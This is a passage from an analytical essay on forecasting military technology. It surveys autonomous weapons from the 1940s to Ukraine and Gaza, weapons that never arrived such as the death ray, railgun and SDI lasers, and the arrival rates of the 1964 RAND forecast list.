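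The land vehicle was supposed to cross open country at up to 60 kilometres per hour. In its first demonstration, in 1985, it followed a paved road for about a kilometre at less than walking pace. By 1987 it could reach about 20 kilometres per hour on a road, and DARPA closed the project soon afterwards. The pilot's assistant flew only in simulators, but a planning aid for the Pacific Fleet reached users. The programme cost about $1 billion over ten years.

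The plan's own figures implied a longer timeline. It estimated that the vehicle's vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, while comparable computers then managed 30 to 40 million. That required a 250- to 3,300-fold increase, or roughly 8 to 12 doublings. If computing speed doubled every two years, the machine would be ready between 1999 and 2006. The plan allowed ten years, which was enough for only five doublings. Five driverless vehicles finished DARPA's 132-mile desert race in October 2005.

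The agreement is partly luck, because the race cars followed satellite coordinates and used laser rangefinders. DARPA also had reason to be optimistic, because the programme was funding new computer designs meant to beat the ordinary rate of improvement. But a forecast that assumed ordinary progress would have been about right.

In 1984 the computer scientists Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman criticised the plan on other grounds, arguing that no one could rely on such machines in situations their designers had not foreseen. Faster computers did not remove that objection, and it reappears in most later arguments about automatic weapons.

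### Two borders

In 2006 Samsung Techwin unveiled the SGR-A1, a fixed machine gun with cameras and heat sensors that could detect a person more than a mile away and prompt them for a password. South Korea's army installed it on trial in 2010 in the Demilitarized Zone, which nobody may enter, so anyone found there counts as an intruder. Press reports described an automatic firing mode, but the company said that year that the gun could not fire without an operator. Kallenborn nevertheless lists it with the Phalanx among existing autonomous weapons.

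Around 2008 Israel began mounting remotely operated machine guns along the fence around Gaza. Sensors alert a soldier in a control room, who looks through a camera and fires. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on the guns and on the towers that linked them to their operators, and the system failed. A sentry that needed no link to an operator would have been harder to disable, but it would have had to tell attackers from civilians, and both were crossing the fence that morning.

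| System | Detects | Identifies | Decides on the target | Fires or steers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO torpedo, 1943 | Person, then machine | Person | Person | Machine |
| Phalanx in automatic mode, 1980 | Machine | Machine, by speed and course | Machine, once a person turns the mode on | Machine |
| Harpy, developed in the 1980s | Machine | Machine, by radar signal | Machine, within an area a person chose | Machine |
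| Israeli border gun, about 2008 | Machine and person | Person | Person | Person |
| SGR-A1, 2010 | Machine | Person | Person | Person |

The lag from Dick's 1953 story depends on the definition of the weapon. A weapon that completes an attack alone arrived in 1943, ten years before the story, so the lag is minus ten years. An armed sentry on land that watches by itself arrived in 2010, a lag of 57 years. If the sentry must also decide to shoot people, there is no end date, and the lag is at least 73 years so far. Under the ICRC's definition, the weapon arrived in 1980 or earlier, because the Phalanx meets that definition.

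### "Slaughterbots" and its critic

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, released the short film "Slaughterbots" to coincide with United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In the film, a company presents a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies to the victim's forehead and sets off an explosive charge. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones for mass killings. The computer scientist Stuart Russell closes the film with an appeal for a ban.

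Scharre responded on 22 December in an article, the opening of which his institute, CNAS, posted as *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He called the film "very much science fiction" but did not deny that people could build the drone. He disputed four assumptions, quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018): that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. He judged these assumptions "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful."

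Russell and three colleagues replied point by point, and Scharre responded in early 2018. According to the opening of his response (CNAS, 2018), the two sides by then agreed on what was technically feasible but disagreed about sociology, politics and how institutions react.

The British government came closer to dismissing autonomous weapons outright. At a UN meeting in 2015, it argued that they "do not and may never" exist, according to CNAS (2015). British doctrine at the time called a machine "autonomous" only if it could understand a commander's higher intent. No drone in 2026 clearly does that, so the claim still holds under the British definition, though not under the ICRC's.

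### Libya, 2020

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that, during an offensive near Tripoli a year earlier, forces of Libya's recognised government had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating troops with drones or with "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. The panel said operators had programmed these systems to attack without a data link. Newspapers described the attack as the first autonomous killing.

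As Vincent notes, the panel did not state outright that a drone killed anyone without supervision, and the passage lumps several weapons together. Kallenborn thought the wording "heavily implies" autonomous use, while Jack McDonald of King's College London thought it showed only that the drone could be used that way. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* adds that war and the pandemic had forced the panel to work mostly from testimony and social media. Without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals, it is hard to see how anyone could have known that they were flying without human control.

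STM, which makes the Kargu-2, advertises it as using machine learning to engage vehicles or people, and the lawyer Hitoshi Nasu, in Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), accepts that it is designed to select human targets. After the UN report, however, EurAsian Times quoted STM's chief executive as saying that an operator presses a button. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, Ismail Demir, a senior Turkish defence official, also denies autonomous use but says that the capability could technically be added. Because advertising autonomy helps to sell the drone and denying its use helps to avoid blame, neither the publicity nor the denials are good evidence of what happened near Tripoli.

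The Libyan case is therefore weak evidence against Scharre, who had already granted that the technology existed. It is most relevant to his confidence that governments can control such weapons, because Turkey sent the drones into a country under a UN arms embargo.

### The four assumptions in 2026

Of Scharre's doubts, the one about mass production has held up worst. Ukraine alone now makes drones by the million, and Choussat (2026) attributes 80 percent of the war's casualties to drones. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* summarizes the reply by Russell's group as predicting an incentive to build large drone armies. But Scharre specifically doubted that governments would build micro-drones "as weapons of mass destruction", and armies have used their drones mainly against soldiers and vehicles, one or a few at a time. Most of these drones are also much larger than the film's, and a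 person picks the target.

**Defences.** Scharre wrote that something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the film's drones, and both armies in Ukraine now hang nets over roads and positions. Choussat describes the damage as done by the few drones that get past jamming, guns, interceptors and nets. In September 2026 the retired American general David Petraeus estimated that defenders can bring down 90 percent of drones, but he saw "no defence" against coordinated swarms (Hauschild, 2026, *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus*). Neither side had yet fielded such swarms. Scharre was right about single drones, but the question he was really asked was about swarms, and it is still open.

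Scharre doubted that terrorists could get autonomous weapons on a military scale, but he also wrote that the technology for turning hobby drones into crude ones was already too widespread to stop. By early 2018 he was citing an attack on a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones; *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* gives the number as 31, at about $200 each. War on the Rocks notes that those drones flew to preset coordinates, so they did not choose their targets.

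**Large coordinated attacks.** *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (Scharre, 2018) predicted that non-state groups would launch more drone attacks, on a larger scale and with more autonomy, but were unlikely to cause mass destruction. Attacks have since grown, but none by such a group has come close to the one in the film. The closest match to the film's method came from a state, when Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from trucks deep inside Russia in June 2025 and struck parked bombers. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports Ukraine's claim that software took over when the signal dropped.

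Scharre was wrong or half wrong about production, right so far about terrorists, and right about defences as long as drones do not coordinate. His reply is better evidence about how people would use the weapon than about when it would arrive, because he gave no date. A few months later, in May 2018, the Carnegie Council's introduction to a talk by Scharre (2018) described the technology as "not there yet, but it will be very soon."

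### What drones in Ukraine choose for themselves

Jamming is the main reason for giving a drone more autonomy. An ordinary attack drone's radio link to its pilot is weakest near the target, where the drone is low and close to enemy jammers. With lock-on guidance, the pilot still finds and identifies the target and decides whether to attack. Once the pilot selects the target on the screen, software tracks it and steers the drone for the last stretch.

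This version spread fast. At the time of the June 2025 strike, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale. By January 2026 drones were sometimes completing the final seconds of an attack alone, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of *New York Times* reporting. By July Trench Art had titled a report on strikes against Russian supply lines *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026).

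The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) reports that, by official figures for August, more than 200 Ukrainian companies were developing AI-enabled drones and more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems were in use at the front. The cheapest guidance module from one maker, The Fourth Law, costs $150. That adds about 30 percent to the price of a basic attack drone, which Choussat puts at $500.

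Performance is harder to establish. The head of the defence ministry's AI centre says its video-analysis software detects about 70 percent of enemy equipment, in 2.2 seconds, but he gives no false-alarm rate. The chief executive of The Fourth Law wants independent benchmarks. Some early AI targeting systems did not work well.

Russia probably has the clearest case of a drone that performs all four functions. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian technicians who took apart captured V2Us found no parts for an operator's link, but they found a computer able to run recognition software. Observers also saw V2Us fly through jamming, select targets and fly in groups by following visual markings. According to CSIS, the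 casualties have included civilians.

That is much better evidence than the UN panel had in Libya, because a drone with no receiver cannot take orders in flight. But it comes from Russia's enemy, and although it shows that nobody approves the strike, it does not show how well the drone identifies what it hits. In the four functions, the V2U resembles the Harpy of the 1980s, except that it has to recognise things by sight, while the Harpy recognises a radar signal.

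Claims about other Russian systems have fared worse:

| System | What the maker or user claims | What outside evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Lancet attack drone | A feature called "Ira" takes over the final approach, even against moving vehicles | Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that footage of one publicised strike looked like human control |
| Kronshtadt's Grom | Commands a swarm of up to ten small drones | Still in development in 2024; CSIS found no confirmed use of such swarms |
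| Geran and Molniya strike drones | Ukrainian specialist Serhii Beskrestnov reports onboard target recognition and final guidance, in extensive use | Consistent with AI chips found in wreckage; nobody has published how often they choose targets unaided |

Most of this equipment comes from the consumer market. Among 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian drones, CSIS traces 57 percent of the processors to American firms. As with the missile and the satellite, a shared component shortened the time to fielding, but anyone could buy this one.

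Ukrainian practice remains more cautious. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes full autonomy as an aspiration, with people still overseeing engagement decisions. In September 2026, McAuliffe wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that a battlefield dominated by fully autonomous drones had "not yet arrived", though she thinks hundreds or thousands could plausibly be operating within a few years. One probable example in Russian service is consistent with her assessment.

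### Gaza: a machine that names the target

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army was using a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants for bombing. According to Longreads' summary of the report, Lavender chose people based on patterns of behaviour, with "little human oversight". Intelligence officers told the reporters that it had marked as many as 37,000 people and that checking a name sometimes took about twenty seconds. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

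If the officers are right, Lavender identified the targets, a person formally approved them, and a pilot dropped the bombs. The usual definitions of an autonomous weapon exclude Lavender because people released every bomb, so a history that dates autonomy by who releases the weapon will omit it. Yet a person who approves a name in twenty seconds may exercise less judgement than the sailor who decides whether to switch on a Phalanx.

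### Sentries on the ground

Ground robots are common in Ukraine, but few are sentries. An article from early 2026, excerpted on the link blog skybrian-links, reported thousands of them along the front, most carrying supplies or evacuating the wounded. Some with remotely controlled machine guns had been tested. In February, *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) described a front line increasingly held by machines. By summer, Ukraine was combining air and ground drones to retake territory, according to *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* (Tucker, 2026). AI target detection now helps some ground robots spot soldiers and vehicles at longer range. In August, assaults led by autonomous robots were still only planned.

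Automatic turrets are most advanced where they shoot at other machines. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* describes anti-drone gun turrets such as Ukraine's Sky Sentinel as increasingly viable. The Phalanx has defended ships in a similar way since 1980. The task suits automation because a fast object heading for a defended place is easy to identify as hostile, whereas a person walking towards a trench may be attacking, surrendering or lost.

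| Field | Homing torpedo | Ship defence gun | Armed ground sentry | Drone that picks targets by sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fiction | No agreed candidate | No agreed candidate | Dick, 1953 (57) | Dick, 1953 (72) |
| First serious proposal | German work, 1930s | About 1970 (10) | Prowler, mid-1980s (about 25) | Strategic Computing, 1983 (42) |
| First funded programme | FIDO, late 1941 (1½) | About 1970 (10) | South Korea, 2003 (7) | Strategic Computing, 1983 (42) |
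| First working test | 1942 | 1973 | By 2006 | Not public |
| First fielding | 1943 | 1980 | 2010, with a soldier firing; none confirmed without one by December 2026 | V2U, 2025, probable |
| Wide use | 1943–45 | 1980s | Remotely fired guns only | Not yet |
| Main dismissals | None prominent | None prominent | Ornstein and colleagues, 1984 (reliability) | United Kingdom, 2015; Scharre, 2017 (use, not feasibility) |
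| Funding | Steady | Steady | Small and intermittent | Large 1983–93; very large since 2022 |
| War or peace | War | Peace | Peace, on armed borders | Peace, then war |

The figures in brackets are years to first fielding, which for the ground sentry means the 2010 version. Missile and satellite end dates are firm because outsiders can see a launch. A drone's autonomy depends mostly on software, and as Kallenborn says of the Kargu-2, one that attacks by itself looks exactly like one under manual control. An army could already have let a drone attack by itself without outsiders knowing, so the last two columns can support only "none confirmed".

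## Weapons that came late or never came

The atomic bomb, the long-range missile, the drone and the reconnaissance satellite appear in popular histories of forecasting because armed forces ended up using them. Such a list cannot give a base rate, because every weapon on it arrived. It also makes the lags look short, because it omits weapons that are still to come. A list drawn up in 1962 would have included the missile and the satellite but not the armed Predator, which was still 39 years away.

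The missing cases are weapons that capable people pursued, often for decades and with public money, but that arrived very late or never.

### The death ray and the sum that led to radar

H. G. Wells gave his Martians a heat ray in 1898. In 1924 the inventor Harry Grindell Matthews told British newspapers that he had a beam that could stop engines, and he lit a lamp and stopped a small motor in his laboratory for Air Ministry officials. The ministry offered him £1,000 if he could stop a petrol engine of its choosing, but he refused. It also had a standing offer of £1,000 for anyone who could kill a sheep with a ray at 100 yards, which nobody ever claimed.

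In January 1935 Harry Wimperis, the Air Ministry's director of scientific research, asked the radio scientist Robert Watson-Watt whether a death ray was possible. Watson-Watt asked his assistant, Arnold Wilkins, to calculate how much radio power would heat eight pints of water from 98 to 105 degrees Fahrenheit at a distance of five kilometres. Wilkins recognised eight pints at 98 degrees as the volume and temperature of the blood in a human body.

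The calculation is easy to repeat. The heating takes about 74,000 joules. At five kilometres, waves sent out evenly in all directions are spread over a sphere of 314 million square metres, and a man's body intercepts at most about one square metre of that. Even if he absorbed everything that reached him, heating him in ten minutes would take a transmitter of nearly 40 billion watts. Britain's most powerful broadcasting station put out 150,000 watts. With an aerial that concentrated the beam a hundredfold, it would still have been more than 2,000 times too weak, and a metal aircraft would have shielded its crew.

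Wilkins added that Post Office engineers had noticed that passing aircraft disturbed their radio reception. Detecting an aircraft takes far less power than harming its pilot, because a sensitive receiver can pick up a tiny fraction of the energy the aircraft reflects. On 26 February 1935 the two men parked a receiver near the BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry and used it to track a bomber for about eight miles. When war began in September 1939, about twenty radar stations were operating along the British coast.

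Radar took under five years from question to service. A forecaster who had written down "radio beams against aircraft" in 1934 would count a quick success, and one who had written "death ray" would count a failure that has now lasted a century. (Armies have recently tested microwave weapons that disable the electronics of small drones, which comes close to what Matthews claimed to do to engines.)

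### The nuclear-powered bomber

A bomber that ran on uranium could have stayed in the air for days. Uranium fission releases nearly two million times as much energy per kilogram as burning jet fuel, so the weight of the fuel hardly matters. General Electric's design passed air through a hot reactor instead of a combustion chamber.

The United States began work on a nuclear-powered aircraft in 1946. According to the chronology *Giving Wings To The Atom*, an expert study, the Lexington Report, judged in 1948 that the aircraft was feasible and would take 15 to 20 years and $2 billion. That put its arrival between 1963 and 1968. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961, after the government had spent about $1 billion. The *Review of Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1963), by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that no aircraft had ever flown on nuclear power and that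 nobody had built a prototype.

The main technical obstacle was shielding the crew from radiation. In the mid-1950s the Air Force flew a working reactor in a converted B-36 bomber to study the problem. The crew compartment weighed about 12 tons, although the reactor produced only around one megawatt and did not drive the aircraft. A heavy jet bomber burns fuel at a rate of roughly 100 megawatts. In 1956 engineers ran a jet engine on reactor heat, but on the ground in Idaho.

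People disagreed about why the programme failed. According to Aviation Week (1963), the auditors blamed continual reviews and changes of direction. General Electric blamed the lack of a military requirement for a slow aircraft with great endurance. Kennedy called the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future "still very remote". These explanations are compatible. Bombers could by then refuel in the air, and the Atlas missile had been on alert since 1959, so no service needed the aircraft badly enough to settle on one design and pay for it.

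The Lexington forecast was never tested, because funding stopped halfway. The case still counts as a non-arrival in a base rate, since a forecaster wants to know whether a weapon will enter service, and lack of interest can prevent that. A nuclear-powered aircraft without a crew can do without most of the shielding. In October 2025 Russia said that its nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Burevestnik, had flown 14,000 kilometres.

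### The electromagnetic gun

A railgun uses no explosive propellant. Current runs up one metal rail, crosses a sliding conductor behind the projectile and returns down a second rail. The magnetic field pushes the conductor forward:

force = ½ × *L′* × current²

Here *L′* is the inductance of the rails per metre, typically about half a millionth of a henry. With a ten-metre barrel, it takes about 3.6 million amperes to give a projectile 32 million joules, enough to launch 11 kilograms at seven times the speed of sound. The current crosses a sliding contact, which heats and gouges the rails. At ten shots a minute, the projectiles alone carry more than five megawatts, and the ship must generate considerably more because much of the energy turns into heat.

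The French inventor André Fauchon-Villeplée patented a railgun around 1920, and German engineers studied one for air defence in 1944. In the 1970s researchers in Canberra fired a three-gram pellet at nearly six kilometres per second, and by about 1980 the U.S. Army and DARPA were paying for railgun development. The U.S. Navy's later programme reached 33 million joules in a 2010 test. In 2014 the Navy announced a sea trial for 2016, but it never took place.

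The U.S. Navy cancelled its railgun in 2021 after spending about $500 million over fifteen years. Lin (2026), in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, attributes the cancellation to worn barrels, a slow rate of fire, the limited electrical power on ships, and competition from hypersonic missiles and lasers. Navy officials had promised a range of over 200 nautical miles and called the gun a "revolutionary leap". No navy is known to have put a railgun into service, but one may still do so. Japan fired a railgun from a ship in 2023, and in December 2025 the U.S. Navy included one in its plans for a large new warship.

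### Lasers and the Strategic Defense Initiative

Theodore Maiman operated the first laser in May 1960. Within eight years, American aircraft began dropping bombs in Vietnam that were guided by a laser pointed at the target. Destroying targets with the beam itself was much harder. The U.S. Air Force brought down a drone with a ground-based laser in 1973, and in 1983 its Airborne Laser Laboratory, a converted transport aircraft, disabled five air-to-air missiles in tests.

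On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed Star Wars, was to stop Soviet missiles in flight. Lasers and particle beams looked attractive because the best moment to hit a missile is the few minutes while its engine burns, before it releases its warheads and decoys. But a satellite or mirror would have to strike from thousands of kilometres away, and a beam spreads as it travels. Leaving out a constant, its intensity at the target is:

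power × (mirror diameter)² ÷ (wavelength × distance)²

A laser that burns through something at three kilometres needs a million times the power to do the same at 3,000 kilometres, unless it has a larger mirror or a shorter wavelength.

SDI officials aimed for a deployment decision in the early 1990s. In 1993 the Pentagon renamed the organisation and turned it towards defence against shorter-range missiles. Lin writes that the programme spent tens of billions of dollars and led to no deployed defensive weapon. That is slightly harsh, because although SDI produced no beam weapon, it also worked on destroying warheads by collision, the method used by the ground-based interceptors that the United States placed in Alaska in 2004.

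### The physicists' study of 1987

The American Physical Society (APS), the main professional body of American physicists, authorised a study of beam weapons in November 1983. The study's chairmen were Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard, who had won a Nobel Prize for work with lasers, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser. Five of the 15 members came from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, the military academy at West Point, Sandia National Laboratories and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, so the panel included people familiar with weapons work.

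The group's access to classified information delayed its report. According to *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons* (Lubkin, 1987), the SDI organisation at first declared about half the draft secret, and in March 1987 returned a cut version that the group rejected. After negotiations restored some of the material, the society published the report on 23 April.

*Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* (Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and colleagues, 1987) found that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence.

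| Device | Best result reported in 1987 | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical laser (hydrogen or deuterium fluoride) | Over 200 kilowatts | At least 100 times |
| Chemical laser (atomic iodine) | 5 kilowatts | At least 100,000 times |
| Excimer laser (pulsed ultraviolet) | 10,000 joules a pulse | At least 10,000 times |
| Free-electron laser, near one micrometre | About 1 megawatt at peak | 100,000 to a million times at peak |
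| Neutral particle beam | Ion accelerators well short in voltage | 100 times in both voltage and share of time running |
| X-ray laser driven by a nuclear explosion | Demonstrated | Unknown; much of the physics unproven |

The group estimated that even in the best circumstances it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to make an informed decision about whether the weapons could work, though it did not call them impossible. In its full report, it saw no prospect of a substantial beam weapon in a missile defence before 2000. It also pointed out that an attacker could harden missiles, add decoys or shoot at the satellites, often for less money and effort than the defender would need to respond.

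Supporters of the programme objected at once. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos National Laboratory disputed ten technical points, which the two chairmen answered one by one in *Debate on APS directed-energy weapons study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel). The directed-energy office of the SDIO, the Pentagon body that ran SDI, said it welcomed informed debate and sent out material giving its view.

Nearly forty years later, no country has a beam weapon that can stop an intercontinental missile. The best test of the group's figures is the Airborne Laser, an iodine laser carried in a Boeing 747. It reached the megawatt class, about 200 times the power of iodine lasers 23 years earlier, and destroyed a missile in a 2010 test. The APS group had called for a 100,000-fold increase. A megawatt could be enough for the 747 because it would have fired from much closer than a satellite, but it would have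 had to circle inside enemy airspace. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, thought the idea failed the test of common sense, and the Pentagon put the aircraft into storage in December 2011 after spending about $5 billion. The end of the Cold War had also reduced the demand for a national shield, so physics alone doesn't explain the outcome.

### Fifty years late, at a shorter range

Lasers that shoot down drones and rockets did arrive. The task is much easier because the targets are flimsy and a few kilometres away, and electrically powered fibre lasers, which industry uses to cut and weld metal, removed the need for tanks of toxic chemicals. In 2014 the U.S. Navy put a 30-kilowatt laser on the USS *Ponce* in the Persian Gulf and authorised the captain to use it in self-defence, though it was officially a demonstration. Israel's defence ministry announced in May 2025 that prototype lasers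 had shot down enemy drones during the war that began in 2023. In December 2025 the army received its first Iron Beam, a laser in the 100-kilowatt class.

Lin wrote in spring 2026 that the United States had fully deployed no directed-energy weapon and that nobody had documented a laser kill in battle. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Israeli announcement, unless "documented" means confirmed by someone other than the user. The laser on the *Ponce* came 54 years after the first laser, and Iron Beam came 65 years after it.

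The figures in brackets below are years to first fielding, and a plus sign means the weapon had not been fielded by December 2026. How to count these unfinished cases is a question for the probability calculation.

| Field | Death ray | Nuclear-powered bomber | Railgun | Short-range laser | Beam defence against long-range missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fiction | Wells, 1898 (128+) | No agreed candidate | No agreed candidate | Wells, 1898 (116 or 127) | No agreed candidate |
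| First serious proposal | None | Studies from 1946 (80+) | Fauchon-Villeplée, about 1920 (about 106+) | After the first laser, 1960 (54 or 65) | Space-laser studies, late 1970s (nearly 50+) |
| First funded programme | None; prize offers only | 1946 (80+) | U.S. Army and DARPA, by about 1980 (about 46+) | Early 1960s (over 50) | SDI, 1983 (43+) |
| First working test | None under independent control | Engine on the ground, 1956 | By the 1970s | 1973 | No complete system |
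| First fielding | None | None; cancelled 1961 | None confirmed | *Ponce*, 2014, as a trial; Iron Beam, 2025 | None |
| Optimists' date | Working already, 1924 | 1963–68 | Trial at sea by 2016 | No single date | Decision by the early 1990s |
| Main dismissals | Wilkins and Watson-Watt, 1935 (power) | Kennedy, 1961 (usefulness) | None prominent | None prominent | None outright; 1987 study found too little known |
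| Funding | Negligible | About $1 billion, unsteady | About $500 million from the U.S. Navy alone | Intermittent | Tens of billions |
| War or peace | Peace | Peace, with a rival power | Peace at home | Peace, then war | Peace, with a rival power |

### Starting from a list made in advance

Adding four weapons that have not arrived and one that came late to a handful of successes does not produce a base rate either, because an analyst who looks for failures can find as many as they need for their argument. The remedy is to use cases that someone chose in the past, from a list drawn up at a known date, such as a government forecast, the lines of a programme budget or a magazine's predictions. The analyst keeps every item on the list, including the implausible ones, and writes down what will count as arrival, and by when, before checking any of them.

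Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (RAND, 1964) provides a suitable list. They questioned 82 experts about the future over several rounds, showing them a summary of the answers each time. The weapons panel proposed 58 developments and dropped 26 as too unlikely or too ineffective. The other 32 divide roughly as follows, counting a weapon as having arrived if some armed force has issued or stockpiled it.

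| Outcome by December 2026 | Items on the 1964 list |
|---|---|
| In use or stockpiled before the study (5) | Small nuclear weapons for ground troops; tear gas and water cannon; incapacitating chemical agents; incapacitating germs; lethal germs |
| Arrived since (8) | Miniature sensors; rapid movement of troops worldwide; laser rangefinders and illuminators; an orbiting reconnaissance station; intelligence analysis by computer; nuclear weapons that penetrate the ground; deep-diving submarines that are hard to detect; directed-energy weapons |
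| Open to argument (7) | Effective anti-submarine defence; longer-endurance aircraft, perhaps nuclear-powered; an automated battlefield with robot sentries; effective ground-launched missile defence; intercontinental missiles without nuclear warheads; weather manipulation; dolphins that find submarines |
| Not arrived (8) | Cheap match-lit rocket weapons for infantry; arms that perish after use; germs that destroy the will to resist; missile defence launched from aircraft; missile defence by beam; giant satellite weapons for blackmail; mass hypnosis of enemy populations; mind reading |
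| Not weapons, or too vague to score (4) | New foreign-aid techniques; propaganda and thought control; mobile public-works units; a civil defence plan |

Other scorers would classify some items differently. The Soviet Union flew armed reconnaissance stations with crews in the 1970s, so that entry is fairly secure. The United States seeded clouds over the supply trails into South Vietnam from 1967 to 1972, but nobody could show how much extra rain fell. RAND's retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), notes that armed forces were already training marine mammals to detect mines, which comes close to the dolphin forecast but does not meet it.

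A list of famous successes has an arrival rate of 100 percent. Of the 28 scorable weapons on the panel's list, 13 arrived, or 46 percent. Five of those 13 already existed when the panel met, and without them the rate is 8 of 23, or 35 percent. Counting every arguable case as a success would raise that 35 percent to 65 percent. If all 26 discarded ideas were weapons and none arrived, the share of the panel's original suggestions that arrived would be 8 in 49, or about one in six.

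Weapons that eventually arrive can also miss their forecast dates. Gordon and Helmer's summary of the world forecast for 1984 included directed-energy weapons of various kinds and "quite effective" ground-launched defences against intercontinental missiles. The nuclear-powered aircraft was still on the list three years after Kennedy cancelled the programme.

This panel worked without secret information, and its members tended to think of projects already under way. Gordon and Helmer admitted that such a study could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs. The list therefore shows what happens to weapons that people expect and leaves out those that surprised everyone.

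Larger sets of forecasts, scored by other people, give similar results. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 innovations, civilian and military, that they considered very likely by 2000. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that a panel of eight judged about 45 percent of them accurate. Hines, a futurist who graded the same items alone, found that 49 percent had clearly occurred. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that at most half of the forecasts about defence were correct, compared with about 80 percent of those about computers and communication. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) reports that fewer than half of the American forecasts from those years had been fulfilled or were on the way to it.

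### Why developers expect too much

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates behind their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected nearly all 100 innovations by 2000, which would make them hugely overconfident, though he acknowledges that the wording is ambiguous.

The most obvious motive for optimism among people who build weapons is money. A programme that ends early never gets the chance to prove its worth, so managers take a risk when they are candid about its problems. The services also compete for the same budget. Lin calls such deliberate exaggeration strategic misrepresentation. He concedes that outsiders cannot tell it from sincere hope, so the evidence for it is largely that the incentive exists.

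Military culture also plays a part. A RAND study of the Army's Future Combat Systems, a planned network of vehicles, drones and sensors that was cancelled after at least $19 billion had been spent, found that managers felt they had to stay positive to keep people motivated. General James Abrahamson, who directed SDI, said the country could do "just about anything, technically," if it decided to. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, argued that the problems would be solved because the goal was so desirable.

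Lin's psychological causes are more general. In the planning fallacy, people estimate from the best case for their own project and ignore how similar projects turned out. In motivated reasoning, they require less evidence to believe welcome news than unwelcome news. Psychologists have good evidence for both biases, but Lin's weapons examples are mostly hypothetical, so we can only guess how much either bias contributed to any particular failure.

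Developers also tend to assume that the enemy will not adapt. In 1971 Melvin Laird, then defence secretary, called missiles with several separately aimed warheads the last frontier of American advantage in nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union soon built its own, on larger missiles that could carry more warheads. Developers of missile defence made the same assumption. The Army's research director told Congress in 1961 that no competent technical person he knew questioned any facet of the Army's interceptor system, and in 1966 the Army secretary said all the major engineering problems had been solved. A successor system went into service in North Dakota in 1975 and closed within months, because it cost too much and would probably not have stopped a large attack.

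Lin selects his examples from technologies that officials had praised extravagantly, which biases his sample towards disappointments, the opposite of the bias in lists of famous successes. He offers one counterexample, the satellite navigation system now called GPS. In 1977 congressional auditors criticised the proposed system because its intended users had not formally established a need for it, but nearly every American weapon and vehicle now depends on it.

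In May 2025 President Trump said that Golden Dome, a shield against missile attack on the United States, would be working in about three years at a cost of $175 billion. That promise will be easy to check. Lin uses a project with that price and timetable to illustrate the planning fallacy.

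## What the experts' dismissals were worth

President Trump gave a date and a price for Golden Dome, but experts who dismiss a technology are seldom so specific. They call it "moonshine" or "bilge", reporters shorten the quote, and decades later someone cites it as proof that they were wrong. Scoring a dismissal fairly takes six steps.

1. Find the earliest wording and its date. Most quotations of Vannevar Bush on the 3,000-mile rocket leave out his conditions about the warhead and its accuracy.
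2. Note what the speaker had actually worked on. Admiral Leahy knew explosives, but only chemical ones.
3. List the conditions. "With present methods" narrows a claim a great deal.
4. Classify the claim as impossible, not soon, not useful or too costly. If a remark makes two claims, score each separately.
5. Write down a deadline. If the speaker gave none, allow five years for "not yet" or "at present" and ten for "many years". "Impossible" and "too costly" have no limit. These lengths are arbitrary, so fix them before looking up the outcome.
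6. Score the claim. "Impossible" and "not soon" fail if the weapon works before the deadline, and "too costly" fails if someone pays for it. Judge "not useful" by the version the speaker was assessing.

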